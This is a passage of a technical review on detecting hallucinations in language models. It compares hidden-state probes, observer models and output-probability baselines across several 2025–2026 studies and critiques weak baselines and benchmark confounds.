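
Confidence did better in all five models with at least 410 million parameters, by 0.02 to 0.10. (The paper's text counts six such models and gives a largest gap of 0.157, but its own table doesn't support either figure.)

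However, the probes were at a disadvantage. They used the hidden state just before the answer or at one of the next few positions, whereas the confidence score covered the whole answer. Probes often work best at the end of the exact answer, which may come after those positions. These probes were also trained on only 500 examples.

The paper argues that the real advantage of probes is that they can give a warning before the model writes anything. For the four largest models, these early warnings scored between 0.60 and 0.66, which is better than chance but weak, and some of that performance may come from recognising hard questions. The model's probabilities for its first token are also available at that point, but the paper doesn't test them separately.

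In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether the probe's signal could correct errors by adding a multiple of the mean-shift direction to the hidden state just before the answer. Across seven models and six strengths, this never turned a wrong answer into a correct one. The direction may accompany errors without causing them, or a change at one layer and one token may be too crude to correct them.

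### The same probe against two baselines

Two versions of one paper show how much the measured gain from hidden states depends on the baseline. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) used hidden states to choose between supplied answers. The method averaged the difference between the hidden states of correct and wrong answers to fifty questions, then picked whichever new answer lay furthest along that direction. The baseline picked the answer whose text the model assigned the highest probability after the question. On school science questions, using hidden states raised accuracy from 44% to 67% for Gemma-2-2B and from 41% to 61% for Qwen-2.5-1.5B.

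The probability of a text is a weak baseline because it also depends on the text's length and wording. The revised paper, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, adds baselines that label the answer options with letters. The hidden-state direction scored below the best of these baselines in all 36 comparisons outside TruthfulQA, by 3.4 to 26.0 percentage points.

TruthfulQA is the exception, but it contains popular misconceptions, for which a model's confidence is a poor guide to truth. A probe trained on labelled examples can learn that familiar-sounding claims are often wrong on this benchmark without finding knowledge that the model fails to express.

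In the paper's first version, the correctness directions for school science, biology and TruthfulQA were all nearly perpendicular to one another in two of the models, with absolute cosines below 0.15. The revision reports that directions agree across knowledge benchmarks and are nearly perpendicular only to the TruthfulQA direction. This fits a correctness signal shared by factual tasks much better than a different signal for every dataset.

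A baseline can also be weak because of a software bug. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) examined LM-Polygraph, a library of confidence measures. One measure is computed by prompting the model to judge whether its answer is true and reading the probability of the word "True". Qwen3 models responded with the option's label instead, so the library read the wrong token. On 500 TriviaQA questions, the measure scored −0.013 on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is a perfect ranking, so almost any probe would have beaten it. Reading the right token raised the score to 0.756.

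### Why other comparisons favour probes

Several studies find that probes detect hallucinations better than methods based on model outputs. On Mistral's TriviaQA answers, the exact-answer probe in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* scored 0.85. The best detector based on output scores, which used the lowest score of any token in the exact answer, scored 0.75. On long answers, the linear probe in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* scored 0.16 higher than perplexity.

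*Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that linear models trained on hidden states from only a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language model did in its written answers, especially for less common statistics. This held for language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. It suggests that hidden states contain information missing from the model's written answers. However, this comparison didn't include the model's output probabilities, and the task was estimation rather than error detection.

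The results conflict partly because the baselines differ. A single output score leaves out information that a trained combination of several scores can use, and unlike a probe, it is not trained on labels. Token position also matters, because the exact-answer probe read the most informative token and the probes in *Detection Without Correction* may not have.

The length of the answer probably matters as well. In a one-word answer, a low probability usually means the model is unsure of the fact. In a long biography, it may only mean that there were many true things to say next. If a model is equally likely to mention any of five cities where someone worked, each has a probability of 0.2 even though all five are correct. A probe trained on labelled examples can learn to ignore that kind of uncertainty.

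The usefulness of an output score also depends on the task. When a model chooses between lettered options, the probabilities of the letters compare the candidates directly, which is what Armstrong and colleagues needed. Li, Ma and Wang had to rank answers to different questions by how likely they were to be wrong. Hidden states may help more there because they also carry information about how hard each question is for the model.

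### Another model as the reader

If a document contains everything needed to check an answer, a second model, called an observer, can process both to check for unsupported claims. The observer generates no text. The probe uses its hidden states instead of those of the model that wrote the answer.

*Grounding Probes* tested four observer models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on RAGTruth. The probe averages the observer's hidden states over the response at a middle layer, reduces the average to 512 directions and applies logistic regression. The researchers trained it on 15,090 responses from six generators, including GPT-4, and it scored 0.879 to 0.894 on the test set.

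Combining generators with very different error rates inflates those scores, as does combining RAGTruth's tasks. The probe on the largest observer averaged 0.857 when scored separately on each generator, ranging from 0.811 for GPT-4 to 0.916 for Llama-2-13B. Leaving a generator out of the training data appeared to lower the score by at most about 0.02.

The study didn't test probes on the generators' own hidden states. The nearest comparison is with Dubanowska and colleagues, whose linear probe on Llama-2-7B scored 0.80 on that model's responses. The observer probe scored 0.842 on responses from Llama-2-7B, so good detection on this benchmark doesn't require access to the generator. The difference in scores doesn't show that an observer's hidden states are better than the generator's, because the observer was a newer model with twice as many parameters.

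The observers' hidden states revealed more than their direct answers. When asked whether a response contained anything unsupported, the four observer models scored between 0.418 and 0.728. But the researchers used one prompt for all four models, while the probe was trained on thousands of labelled examples.

The observer probes transferred unevenly to HaluEval, scoring 0.837 to 0.943 on questions, 0.682 to 0.804 on dialogue and 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries, even though RAGTruth includes summaries. Using a separate reader therefore helps probes transfer to new generators but does not solve transfer to new datasets. Probes trained on at least 100,000 answers to factual questions, with no passages to check the answers against, scored only 0.64 to 0.72 on RAGTruth, so this training did not make up for lacking the right kind of labels.

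An earlier observer study, *A Single Direction of Truth*, reported even higher scores on errors that another model had been asked to write. With a Gemma-2 observer, a linear probe at the final full stop reached F1 scores of 0.97 and 0.99 on two sets of news summaries. On ContraTales, a set of short stories whose last sentence may contradict the first (a bald man goes for a haircut), it scored 0.75 with the 9-billion-parameter observer and 0.84 with the 27-billion-parameter one. The news scores may be too high, because GPT-4.1 wrote the false sentences and may have done so in a recognisable style. The ContraTales scores probably better reflect how well the probe detects contradictions, although a language model wrote those endings too.

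The same study used the direction to steer Gemma-2-2B as it wrote summaries. Steering strongly towards hallucination raised the rate of unsupported summaries to 86%. Steering equally strongly the other way gave a rate of 35%, but raised the repetition rate to 84%. The direction influences what the model writes, but part of its effect seems to be changing how much the model repeats existing text.

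Only one of these studies directly compares an observer with the generator on the same text. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) trained classifiers to find the first token of each unsupported passage in Mistral-7B's answers to RAGTruth questions. The classifiers used the hidden states of either Mistral or SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve. Guessing scores 0.005 on this measure because so few tokens begin an unsupported passage.

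| Classifier | Mistral's hidden states | SmolLM2's hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Small neural network, one token at a time | 0.172 | 0.130 |
| Recurrent network | 0.205 | 0.193 |
| Recurrent network with rules for label order | 0.172 | 0.227 |
| The same, with attention | 0.221 | 0.242 |
| BERT with rules for label order | 0.043 | 0.079 |

The smaller observer gave the best result, so its advantage can't be due to size. But the test set had only 57 such tokens, each result comes from a single training run, and the two simplest classifiers did better with Mistral's own hidden states. The two sources were probably about equally useful.

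For this kind of checking, a detector may not need hidden states. Itkin (2026), in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, scored each word of RAGTruth responses using its overlap with the source, an entailment model's output for each sentence, and the word's surprisal under a small language model. A recurrent network that processed these features in order averaged 0.840, compared with 0.730 for logistic regression on one word at a time. In a single run, the text features alone scored 0.832. Performance fell by less than 4% on generators left out of training. Word-level and response-level scores aren't directly comparable, but much of the evidence of unsupported claims is in the text.

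### Errors of recall

Recalling facts is different, because the evidence may not be in the text. Suppose a model names the birthplace of an obscure poet. An observer that never learned the answer can't check it, but the first model's hidden states might show whether it remembered the city or guessed.

*Masked by Consensus* tested whether a model's hidden states hold private information about whether it will answer a question correctly, meaning information that other models' hidden states lack. It compared probes trained to predict the model's correctness from its own hidden states for the question with probes trained to predict it from other models' hidden states. On standard tests, the two did about equally well. The researchers suspect this is because models tend to get the same questions right. If two models are both right or both wrong on 90% of questions, a probe that perfectly predicts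 the second model's success is 90% accurate for the first. Only the remaining 10% can show whether the first model's hidden states hold private information.

Evidence from complete answers also suggests that any such advantage is modest. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, probe scores usually fell by no more than 0.04 when the probes' model processed factual answers written by other models. The comparison isn't exact, because other models' errors may be easier or harder to detect.

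*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* gives a reason to expect hidden states to have only a limited advantage over outputs or another model. A model's hidden states must encode its own decision whether to refuse a question, but they need not encode whether an answer is correct, because that depends on the outside world.

The generator's hidden states should therefore help most when it is guessing and least when a false answer comes from strong associations learned in training. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* found that the hidden states for such errors largely overlap with those for correct answers. An observer trained on different data might have learned the right answer, but a common misconception is likely to be in both models' training data.
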